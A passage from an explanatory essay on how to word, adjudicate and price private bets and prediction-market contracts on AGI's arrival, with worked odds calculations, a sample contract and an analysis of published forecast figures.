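Fifth, the terms should say what happens if a source disappears or changes. Metaculus replaces a defunct source with a functional equivalent unless the question says otherwise. Private bettors have no such default. In 2025 two people bet on the American unemployment rate in 2027, and a reader asked what they would do without reliable data. They hadn't discussed it. One suggested using a similar source, while the other expected to pick an arbiter or call off the bet. A replacement can measure something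 slightly different, but keeping the original test requires somebody willing to run it years later.

Adding one or two exceptions may not be enough. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, the odds of a dispute were 3.8 times as high for contracts with any clause for an edge case, such as a postponement or a missing source, as for contracts with none. Among contracts with such clauses, those with fuller coverage had lower odds. They attribute the higher odds to people adding these clauses when they expect trouble, so the clauses probably don't cause the disputes.

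### Grilo's offer

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Vasco Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000 (in January 2025 dollars) at even odds that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. He took his criteria from a 2021 Metaculus question by the user casens, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021, including top-level physical sports, at least as well as the best of them. If the question "resolves non-ambiguously" by the deadline, Grilo pays the following month. If it "does not resolve" by then, his opponent pays in January 2029.

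These terms don't cover the possibility that Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. A commenter, fergusq, pointed out that this could happen even after superintelligence arrives, because the question measures the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, and weak AGI may have no agreed date. Grilo replied that no money would then change hands, which would favor neither side. He said this would lower the bet's expected value for both, but larger stakes could make up for that.

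He is right that the bet would be void, but not that this is neutral. Metaculus is unlikely to call the question ambiguous unless superintelligence has at least arguably arrived. Without it, the question can simply stay open, since its scheduled resolution date is 2200, and Grilo wins. The voids therefore come mostly out of the believer's wins. Suppose a believer sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by the deadline, and a 30% chance that Metaculus will call the question ambiguous if it arrives. The believer then wins 35% of the time and loses 50%, for an expected result of

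$$0.35 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.50 \times \$10{,}000 = -\$1{,}500$$

Doubling the stakes would double the loss.

The wording could hurt Grilo too. Since April 2023, Metaculus has resolved questions as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, and annulled them when the facts are clear but the question is not. If everyone recognised a superintelligence but nobody could measure the interval, annulment would fit better. An opponent could then argue that the question had resolved "non-ambiguously" and demand $10,000. Grilo could prevent this by adding that nobody pays if Metaculus annuls the question or resolves it as ambiguous.

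Another commenter objected that Metaculus might reword the question, remove it or shut down before 2029. Grilo answered that a change in the criteria wouldn't obviously benefit either side. He was open to adding a term that would cancel the bet after any change unless both sides agreed to continue. That would protect them from a bet they never agreed to, but it would also let the losing side back out. In late 2028, a believer who expected to lose could use any small edit to avoid paying $10,000. It would be safer to keep the old wording and cancel only if nobody could apply it any more.

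The new term also wouldn't help if Metaculus shut down or was slow to act. Read literally, the term makes the believer pay if the question disappears, because the question then "does not resolve". The believer also pays if superintelligence arrives in 2027 but Metaculus doesn't recognise it until 2030.

Other objections were about the money. One commenter expected to end up either dead with an extra $10,000 or alive and owing $10,000. Grilo offered a later deadline. If a believer gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the new date, and an 80% chance of receiving the winnings if it arrives, the expected profit is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.4$, or 8% of the stake. He accepted that no deadline would suit someone pessimistic enough about getting paid.

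In 2024 Grilo had made a different kind of bet with such a pessimist. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* explains that Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must repay double, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. The terms name a charity to receive the money if Grilo has died. Nobody has to define AGI to settle this bet, but collecting the money could be a problem. One commenter had heard secondhand that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

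### Step 6: when the bet is void

Suppose the sceptic who gives AGI a 1 in 5,000 chance adds a void clause that catches 80% of false yes verdicts. The false yes rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. With β still at 10%, the earlier formula gives the probability of a yes verdict as

$$0.0002 \times 0.9 + 0.9998 \times 0.002 \approx 0.218\%$$

Both sides take their stakes back after a void, so fair odds are the probability of a no divided by the probability of a yes. About 0.80% of cases are now void, which leaves 98.98% for no:

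$$\frac{0.9898}{0.00218} \approx 454$$

The sceptic's fair odds lengthen from about 97 to 1 to about 454 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, the sceptic would still lose $1.19 on average, down from $9.19. The sceptic would break even at those odds only if the clause caught about 92% of false yes verdicts.

A clause like this can let the adjudicator void the bet if a system meets the letter of the criteria but is plainly not what the parties said they meant, or if the criteria turn out to be ambiguous. The terms should also say that each side gets its own stake back if the bet is voided. Polymarket can instead settle a contract at 50–50, in which case someone who had bought "no" at 99.9 cents would lose about half their money. Only 0.4% of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample ended in a 50–50 split, a void or another indecisive settlement.

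The disadvantage is that a loser can escape by claiming ambiguity. At 1,000 to 1, voiding the bet saves a sceptic $1,000 if the correct verdict is yes, but saves a believer only $1 if it is no, so most of the pressure to void will come from sceptics. The harm is greater at even odds, where a correct yes is much more likely. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and sceptics persuade the adjudicator to void half of the correct yes verdicts. The believer's chance of winning falls from 45% to 23%, while the chance of losing stays at about 55%.

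In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a trader argues that someone "demanding" N/A, the site's equivalent of a void, is a strong signal against it, and that it is no good to complain about ambiguous criteria after the fact. Metaculus considers late complaints, but it requires stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. Bettors can also discourage late complaints by requiring each side to report unclear wording as soon as they notice it, and by letting only the adjudicator declare a void.

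### Steps 7 and 8: challenges and odds

Even a careful adjudicator can misread a date or miss a document, so each side should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object to a draft verdict. Polymarket's challenge period would be too short for a private bet, where the only people checking may be the bettors. The drawbacks are delay and pointless objections. Polymarket Guide warns of "dispute hunting", in which people look for a technicality before the oracle accepts an answer.

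A fee for failed objections would discourage weak ones. In the 1,000 to 1 bet, reversing the verdict is worth $1,001 to either side. If a failed objection costs $50, objecting is worthwhile only with at least about a 5% chance of success. Once the objection period ends, the verdict should be final. Metaculus sometimes corrects a resolution later, but it is easier to change a forecaster's score than to get money back from a winner.

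The parties should set the odds last, because α and β depend on the exact terms. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the bettor who expects no crash sees about a 4% chance of losing, mostly because of oddities such as fraud bringing down one of the named companies. At 5 to 1, that bettor breaks even with a 16.7% chance of losing, so at 4% the bet makes money on average. At 100 to 1, the same terms would lose money on average. Leaving the odds until last can prolong the bargaining, since each new clause may change them. The growth bettors still finished in two days, working out the clauses on recessions and on counting only humans before they reached their final agreement at 4 to 1.

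### Other ways to limit the damage

The parties can add protections besides a void clause. The table starts from the same sceptic, a false yes rate of 1% and a false no rate of 10%. The effects of each remedy are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

| Remedy | False yes rate (α) | False no rate (β) | Sceptic's fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 97 to 1 |
| Void clause | 0.2% | 10% | 454 to 1 |
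| Two rules must agree, otherwise no | 0.2% | 19% | 462 to 1 |
| Two rules must agree, otherwise void | 0.2% | 1% | 454 to 1 |
| A yes must stand for a year | 0.3% | 11.8% | 314 to 1 |
| Stake split over four milestones | 1% on each | 10% on each | 97 to 1 on each |
| Odds capped at 50 to 1 | 1% | 10% | 97 to 1 |

Requiring two rules to agree works best if they are unlike each other, such as a test score and a judge's decision, because the same system is then less likely to wrongly pass both. Suppose each rule has the starting error rates, and when one gives a false yes, the other does too 20% of the time. Then α is $0.20 \times 1\% = 0.2\%$. But a real AGI must pass both rules, so if their false noes are independent, β rises to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. The parties can instead void the bet when the rules disagree. This lowers β to 1%, the chance that both rules miss a real AGI, but the bet is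 void for another 18% of real AGIs, and the believer wins nothing.

If nobody pays until a yes verdict has stood for a year, outsiders have time to discover a leaked test or a misleading demonstration. Suppose the adjudicator then reverses 70% of false yes verdicts, but also 2% of correct ones. The false-yes rate α falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the false-no rate β rises from 10% to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.98 = 11.8\%$. Believers who expect money to lose its value after AGI will dislike this remedy most.

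Splitting the stake over four milestones makes a total loss much rarer, but it doesn't improve the average result if each milestone is as unlikely as AGI and has the same error rates. If errors are independent, the sceptic's chance of losing at least a quarter of the stake to a false yes rises to 3.9%, but the chance of losing all of it that way is one in 100 million. A believer who deserved to win all four bets would lose at least one 34% of the time, and all four only 0.01% of the time. Milestones can also be easier to define than AGI, though a sceptic about AGI may think that AI will reach some of them. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to split their bet by time instead, into two-year contracts.

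Capping the odds limits how much an error can cost, but doesn't prevent errors. At 50 to 1, the sceptic expects to gain 48 cents for each dollar they could win, and could face a false yes rate of up to 1.9% without expecting to lose money. The cap also means the believer risks the same amount for a smaller prize.

Combining remedies helps, though probably less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. If a void clause caught 80% of false yes verdicts and a year's delay then caught 70% of the rest, α would be 0.06% and the sceptic could reasonably offer 1,000 to 1. But the mistakes that get past a void clause are likely to be the most convincing, so the delay may catch fewer of them. If it caught only 30%, α would be 0.14% and fair odds would be about 628 to 1.

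### A sample contract

These terms are for a private bet at 50 to 1:

1. **Event.** "AGI" means one AI system that can do the work of any remote office worker at least as well as a competent professional. We are betting on what AI can do, whatever anyone calls it. No system that the public could use on 7 October 2026 counts.
2. **Rule.** The verdict is yes if a system that existed by 31 December 2030 (UTC) meets two conditions. It scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3, using the version and Standard harness that ARC Prize used in September 2026, and the adjudicator finds convincing evidence that it meets clause 1. Otherwise the verdict is no.
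3. **Evidence.** Only evidence that is public by 31 March 2031 counts, including test scores. A statement by a company or its staff is not enough by itself.
4. **Adjudicator.** Person A decides, or person B if A is unavailable. Both have confirmed in writing that they know of no current system that meets clause 1.
5. **Sources.** If ARC Prize stops running the test, an independent group may run it under the same conditions. If nobody can, the adjudicator decides on clause 1 alone.
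6. **Void.** Only the adjudicator can void the bet, and only if competent readers could reach opposite verdicts on undisputed facts. Each side then keeps its stake. Missing evidence means no.
7. **Challenge.** The adjudicator sends us a draft verdict by 30 April 2031. Each of us may object once within 30 days, and pays the other $50 if the objection fails. The adjudicator's next decision is final.
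8. **Stakes.** The sceptic pays $5,000 on a yes, and the believer pays $100 on a no, within 30 days of the final verdict. Both sums rise with US consumer prices.

Suppose a system scores 98% in 2029 with a harness its maker designed, but only 70% with the Standard harness, and nothing better appears before the deadline. The verdict is no under clause 2, and the adjudicator doesn't need to decide which harness is fairer. If the system could replace any office worker when it used its maker's harness, this is a false no. A believer worried about that could ask for any publicly available harness to count, but this would leave more for the adjudicator to decide.

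Next, suppose a laboratory's president tells reporters, "Personally, I think we have AGI." Under Clause 3, the adjudicator doesn't have to decide whether the president was speaking for the company, because even a formal announcement would not be enough. The adjudicator would still need a qualifying score and public evidence of what the system can do.

Finally, suppose a laboratory finishes a qualifying system in November 2030 and never releases it. If the laboratory publishes convincing evidence and a qualifying score by the end of March, the verdict is yes, because clause 2 requires only that the system exist, not that it be on sale. If it publishes nothing, the verdict is a false no. Marcus and Brundage's terms are more favorable to the believer because they count tasks that are feasible but untried. Even so, their judges would need some way to learn what a secret system could do.

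The believer should allow for this when accepting the odds. Suppose 10% of AGIs would stay secret past March 2031, and the two conditions would wrongly exclude 19% of the others. β is then $1 - 0.9 \times 0.81$, or about 27%. With α at 0.2%, the believer breaks even if AGI has a 2.4% chance of arriving by the deadline, compared with 2.0% if every verdict were right.

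## What do the odds say about what people believe?

A sceptic who gives AGI a 1 in 5,000 chance but won't bet at 1,000 to 1 looks insincere, because the odds are favourable at that probability. The sceptic can reply that a bet pays on the verdict, so refusing it may only show distrust of the adjudicator. This is a good reply at 1,000 to 1, but it soon stops working at shorter odds, where any remaining reluctance needs another explanation.

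### The case for asking people to bet

Stating a tiny probability risks nothing, so people can be careless about it. The sceptic who moved from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 did so after looking up an old forecast for an independent US presidential candidate for comparison, although nothing about AI had changed.

In a 2012 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". He explains in the blog's *Bets and Beliefs* that careless talkers lose money, and that this risk makes people think harder before they speak. He accepts that bets can conceal beliefs, as when a man named Noah arranged his so that he couldn't lose. But he thinks this is unusual, because most private bets have no close substitute that a bettor could use as a hedge.

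Bryan Caplan, the sceptic in the alien bet with Hanson, thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet on their public views. The economist Tyler Cowen fears that this norm would tax ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It), Caplan replies that it taxes thinking out loud only when the speaker then refuses to back down after constructive criticism. On that view, a sceptic can offer 1 in 5,000 as a guess, but should be ready to bet if they keep defending it.

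### When does a doubtful verdict excuse a refusal?

Suppose someone offers our sceptic 20 to 1, so that the sceptic risks $1,000 to win $50. With a false yes rate of 1% and a false no rate of 10%, the chance of a yes verdict is still about 1.02%, and the sceptic expects to gain

$$0.9898 \times \$50 - 0.0102 \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$39$$

The same error rates that make the bet not worth taking at 1,000 to 1 reduce its value by only about $10 here. Refusing would be justified only if α were above 4.7% or the sceptic's real probability of AGI were above 4.2%, more than 200 times the stated one.

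For a bet on the bare word "AGI", an α of 4.7% is well within the 1% to 10% range estimated from Polymarket's disputes. So a sceptic can reasonably refuse 20 to 1 on loose terms. But the sceptic should then be willing to name stricter terms, or a judge they trust, and bet on that basis. Someone who refuses 20 to 1 under every set of terms, including their own, needs a reason other than the risk of a wrong verdict.

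If α is 1%, taking the no side at 20 to 1 shows only that the sceptic puts the chance of AGI below about 4.2%. Someone who puts it at 1 in 50 would take the same bet as someone who puts it at 1 in 5,000.

Odds can also mislead readers about what the other party believes. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from their 10 to 1 bet, because the odds reflect Brundage's confidence. Marcus would expect to profit on average if he thought AI had less than a 91% chance of succeeding. Both men have also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the verdict decides only who chooses the charities. Brundage risks losing control of where $20,000 goes, which presumably matters less to him than losing the money would.

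### Money tied up for years

Suppose the sceptic has to put the $1,000 into escrow for eight years, where it earns nothing, when a safe investment would have paid 2% a year above inflation. The lost return is

$$\$1{,}000 \times (1.02^8 - 1) \approx \$172$$

Verdict error costs the same bet about $10. Tying up the money costs 16 times as much, which is more than three times the $50 prize. A sceptic should therefore refuse the bet, even if they are certain they are right about AI and the adjudicator is perfect. Verdict error is the larger cost only if the bet settles within about six months.

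Bettors can avoid most of this cost by keeping the stakes invested or by not using escrow, but traders on an exchange may have less choice. In one trade that Struct lists from Polymarket's 2025 contract on an OpenAI announcement, a holder appears to have sold about 1,750 "no" contracts at 99.9 cents each. Waiting for the full dollar would have brought in another $1.75. The seller may have wanted the cash sooner or may have feared a wrong verdict, and we can't tell which from the price.

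Fees also discourage bets at long odds. At 20 to 1, a fee of 1% of the stake would cost the sceptic $10, about as much as verdict error does. But fees can't explain the trade at 99.9 cents, because Struct shows none on that contract.

### Opponents who may not pay

Without escrow, each side has to trust the other. The $300,000 growth bet is really three separate bets, as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out. Andrew Ho would owe $100,000 each to two people, while Moll would owe MacAskill $40,000. If a believer sees an 80% chance of being paid after winning, and is sure to pay after losing, the break-even probability rises from 20% to

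$$\frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 0.8} \approx 24\%$$

Structuring the bet as a loan moves this risk to the sceptic. One sceptic who was asked to bet on AGI refused to make a seven-year loan to a stranger in another country because the stranger might not repay it. That would be a good reason to refuse even if AGI were impossible.

Grilo worked out how much risk of this kind he could accept in his bet with Colbourn. He assumed that money given to charity was worth 5% more for each year sooner it was given. Over 3.67 years that is a factor of 1.20, so a promise to repay double was worth taking if he could expect at least 60% of the repayment. He expected 90%. The bet therefore shows only that he expected to lose less than 40% of the repayment to extinction and default together, not that he thought extinction by 2028 was very unlikely.

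### Money that is worth less after AGI

A believer may expect AGI to make everyone rich, in which case an extra dollar will matter less. Suppose a believer thinks that a dollar won after explosive growth will be worth only a fifth as much to them as a dollar lost without it. At 4 to 1, each dollar staked then wins the equivalent of 80 cents, and the believer needs

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 0.2} \approx 56\%$$

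to break even. Someone who thought explosive growth had an even chance would turn down odds that seem to require only 20%. Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as the growth bettors do, doesn't help, because the problem is how much the believer needs the money and not what it will buy.

Market prices have the same distortion. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain that a price combines the probability of each outcome with the value of extra money in that outcome. If most traders expected AGI to make money less useful, a contract on AGI would trade below the probability they gave it.

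Extinction is the extreme case, since a believer who wins can't collect. Caplan's 2017 post on Econlib describes a bet that avoids this by paying the believer first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Ignoring interest, the terms imply a 50% chance of doom. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to $129, and he would break even at about a 35% chance of doom or default. At 5.5%, it would have grown to $200, and he would break even only if there were no chance of either.

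Caplan says that for him this is mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. He thinks they very likely will, but he considers a higher rate "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. For Yudkowsky, the bet is a loan at about 5.5% above inflation. If a bank would have lent him the money at a lower rate, the bet was a poor deal even if he was certain of doom, unless he also valued making his opinion public.

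### What the published numbers measure

The table gives the latest figures found for the main contracts and forecasts. The exchange prices all date from before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Kalshi's prices for an announcement by any company come from Solflare, and the Manifold estimate comes from The Information.

| Source | What has to happen | Date of figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
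| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 12% |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | April 2026 | 15% |
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI before 2029, 2030 or 2031 | 8 June 2026 | 64%, 71% or 73% |
| Metaculus | One system passes the four "weakly general" tests | Autumn 2026 | Median 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system passes the four harder tests | Autumn 2026 | Median 8 November 2030 |
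| Manifold (play money) | AGI arises | Late 2025 | Even chance by about 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Spring 2026 | Median 2050, if they agree before 2100 |

Kalshi's price implies a 73% chance that some company will have announced AGI by the end of 2030, and Metaculus forecasts put the chance that its harder tests will have been met by then at slightly more than 50%. The forecasts of the institute's experts imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 (25% of the 80% they gave to any agreement before 2100), and presumably a much lower chance by 2030.

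One person could hold all three views without contradiction. Suppose she gives AGI, as she understands it, a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. For the announcement and the tests, suppose β is 10%. For the expert panel it is 50%, because experts may take years to agree. The false yes rates in this table would then reproduce the published figures:

| Rule | False yes rate (α) | Chance of a yes by the end of 2030 |
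|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI | 71% | 73% |
| One system passes Metaculus' harder tests | 46% | 50% |
| Most panellists agree | 0.5% | 5.5% |

If 20 companies each had an independent 6% chance of falsely claiming AGI, the chance of at least one false claim would be 71%, so the rules could in principle account for the entire spread. In practice, some of it must come from differences between the forecasters, since Metaculus' volunteers and the institute's experts are separate groups and would probably disagree under any rule. The best evidence for the effect of the rules is the 38-month gap between the two Metaculus medians, because both come from the same site, whose users presumably hold similar views when they answer either question.

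### Why an announcement price is not a probability of AGI

The announcement price can overstate the probability of AGI, since the bet pays out even if the claim is false. Days after Astra's release, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, had moved his old playlists to Spotify at his request, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

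The price of an OpenAI contract can also be lower than the probability of AGI, because someone else might build it. According to The Information, traders in two Manifold markets made Google DeepMind the favourite to build AGI first. If a contract on an OpenAI announcement trades at 12%, the probability of AGI could therefore be higher or lower than that.

Kalshi's prices for different years are also odd if read as forecasts of the technology. They imply a 7% chance that the first announcement of AGI comes in 2029 and a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. If nobody has announced AGI before the year begins, the chance of an announcement that year is about 19% for 2029 but only 7% for 2030. Another year of work would hardly make AGI so much less likely. Traders may think that companies will either claim AGI soon or drop the term, or the later contracts may trade too little to have sensible prices.

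Long deadlines distort the price further. In June 2026, a trader who was certain that no company would announce AGI before 2031, and who wanted a 2% annual return, would have paid at most 91 cents for a no contract. That trader would have had no reason to push the price of a yes contract below 9 cents, unless the exchange paid interest on the stake.

### Recovering a probability from a price

If these other distortions are small, a reader can use the price as $q$ in Rogan and Gladen's formula, $p = (q-\alpha)/(1-\alpha-\beta)$. The next table does this for Polymarket's price of 12 cents and an imaginary contract at 50 cents. Both calculations set β at 30%, since a laboratory might keep AGI secret or call it something else.

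| Assumed false yes rate (α) | Probability of AGI at 12 cents | Probability of AGI at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.7% | 70.6% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 66.7% |
| 11% | 1.7% | 66.1% |
| 12% | 0% | 65.5% |
| 13% | Below zero | 64.9% |

The implied probability of AGI hardly depends on α when the price is 50 cents, but it depends almost entirely on α when the price is 12 cents. At 12 cents, raising α from 10% to 11% halves the probability of AGI, and raising it to 12% reduces it to zero. Nobody can estimate to within a percentage point how likely OpenAI is to announce AGI without having it, so we can't tell from the price whether the chance of AGI is 10% or zero. A sceptic and a believer could both accept 12 cents as fair if they also disagreed about OpenAI's honesty.

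### Markets that need no verdict

Investors also bet on AI through shares and bonds, which pay out without anyone having to rule on whether AGI has arrived. Cowen calls portfolios people's "real bets", but Caplan objects that they cover only a narrow range of questions, bundled tightly together. Nvidia's shares show the problem. They fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang declared that AGI had arrived, while shares in CoreWeave, which is closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin says share prices reflect too many things to be a good guide, including competition between laboratories and fear of what AI might do.

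Halperin prefers to judge what people believe from real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who believed in 10% growth would demand a real rate of roughly 10%. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, but Halperin does not think they are close to the level such growth would require.

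This avoids α and β but has a proxy gap of its own. Government borrowing and central banks also move real rates, and AGI might arrive without producing 10% growth. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect a machine that can do any office job.
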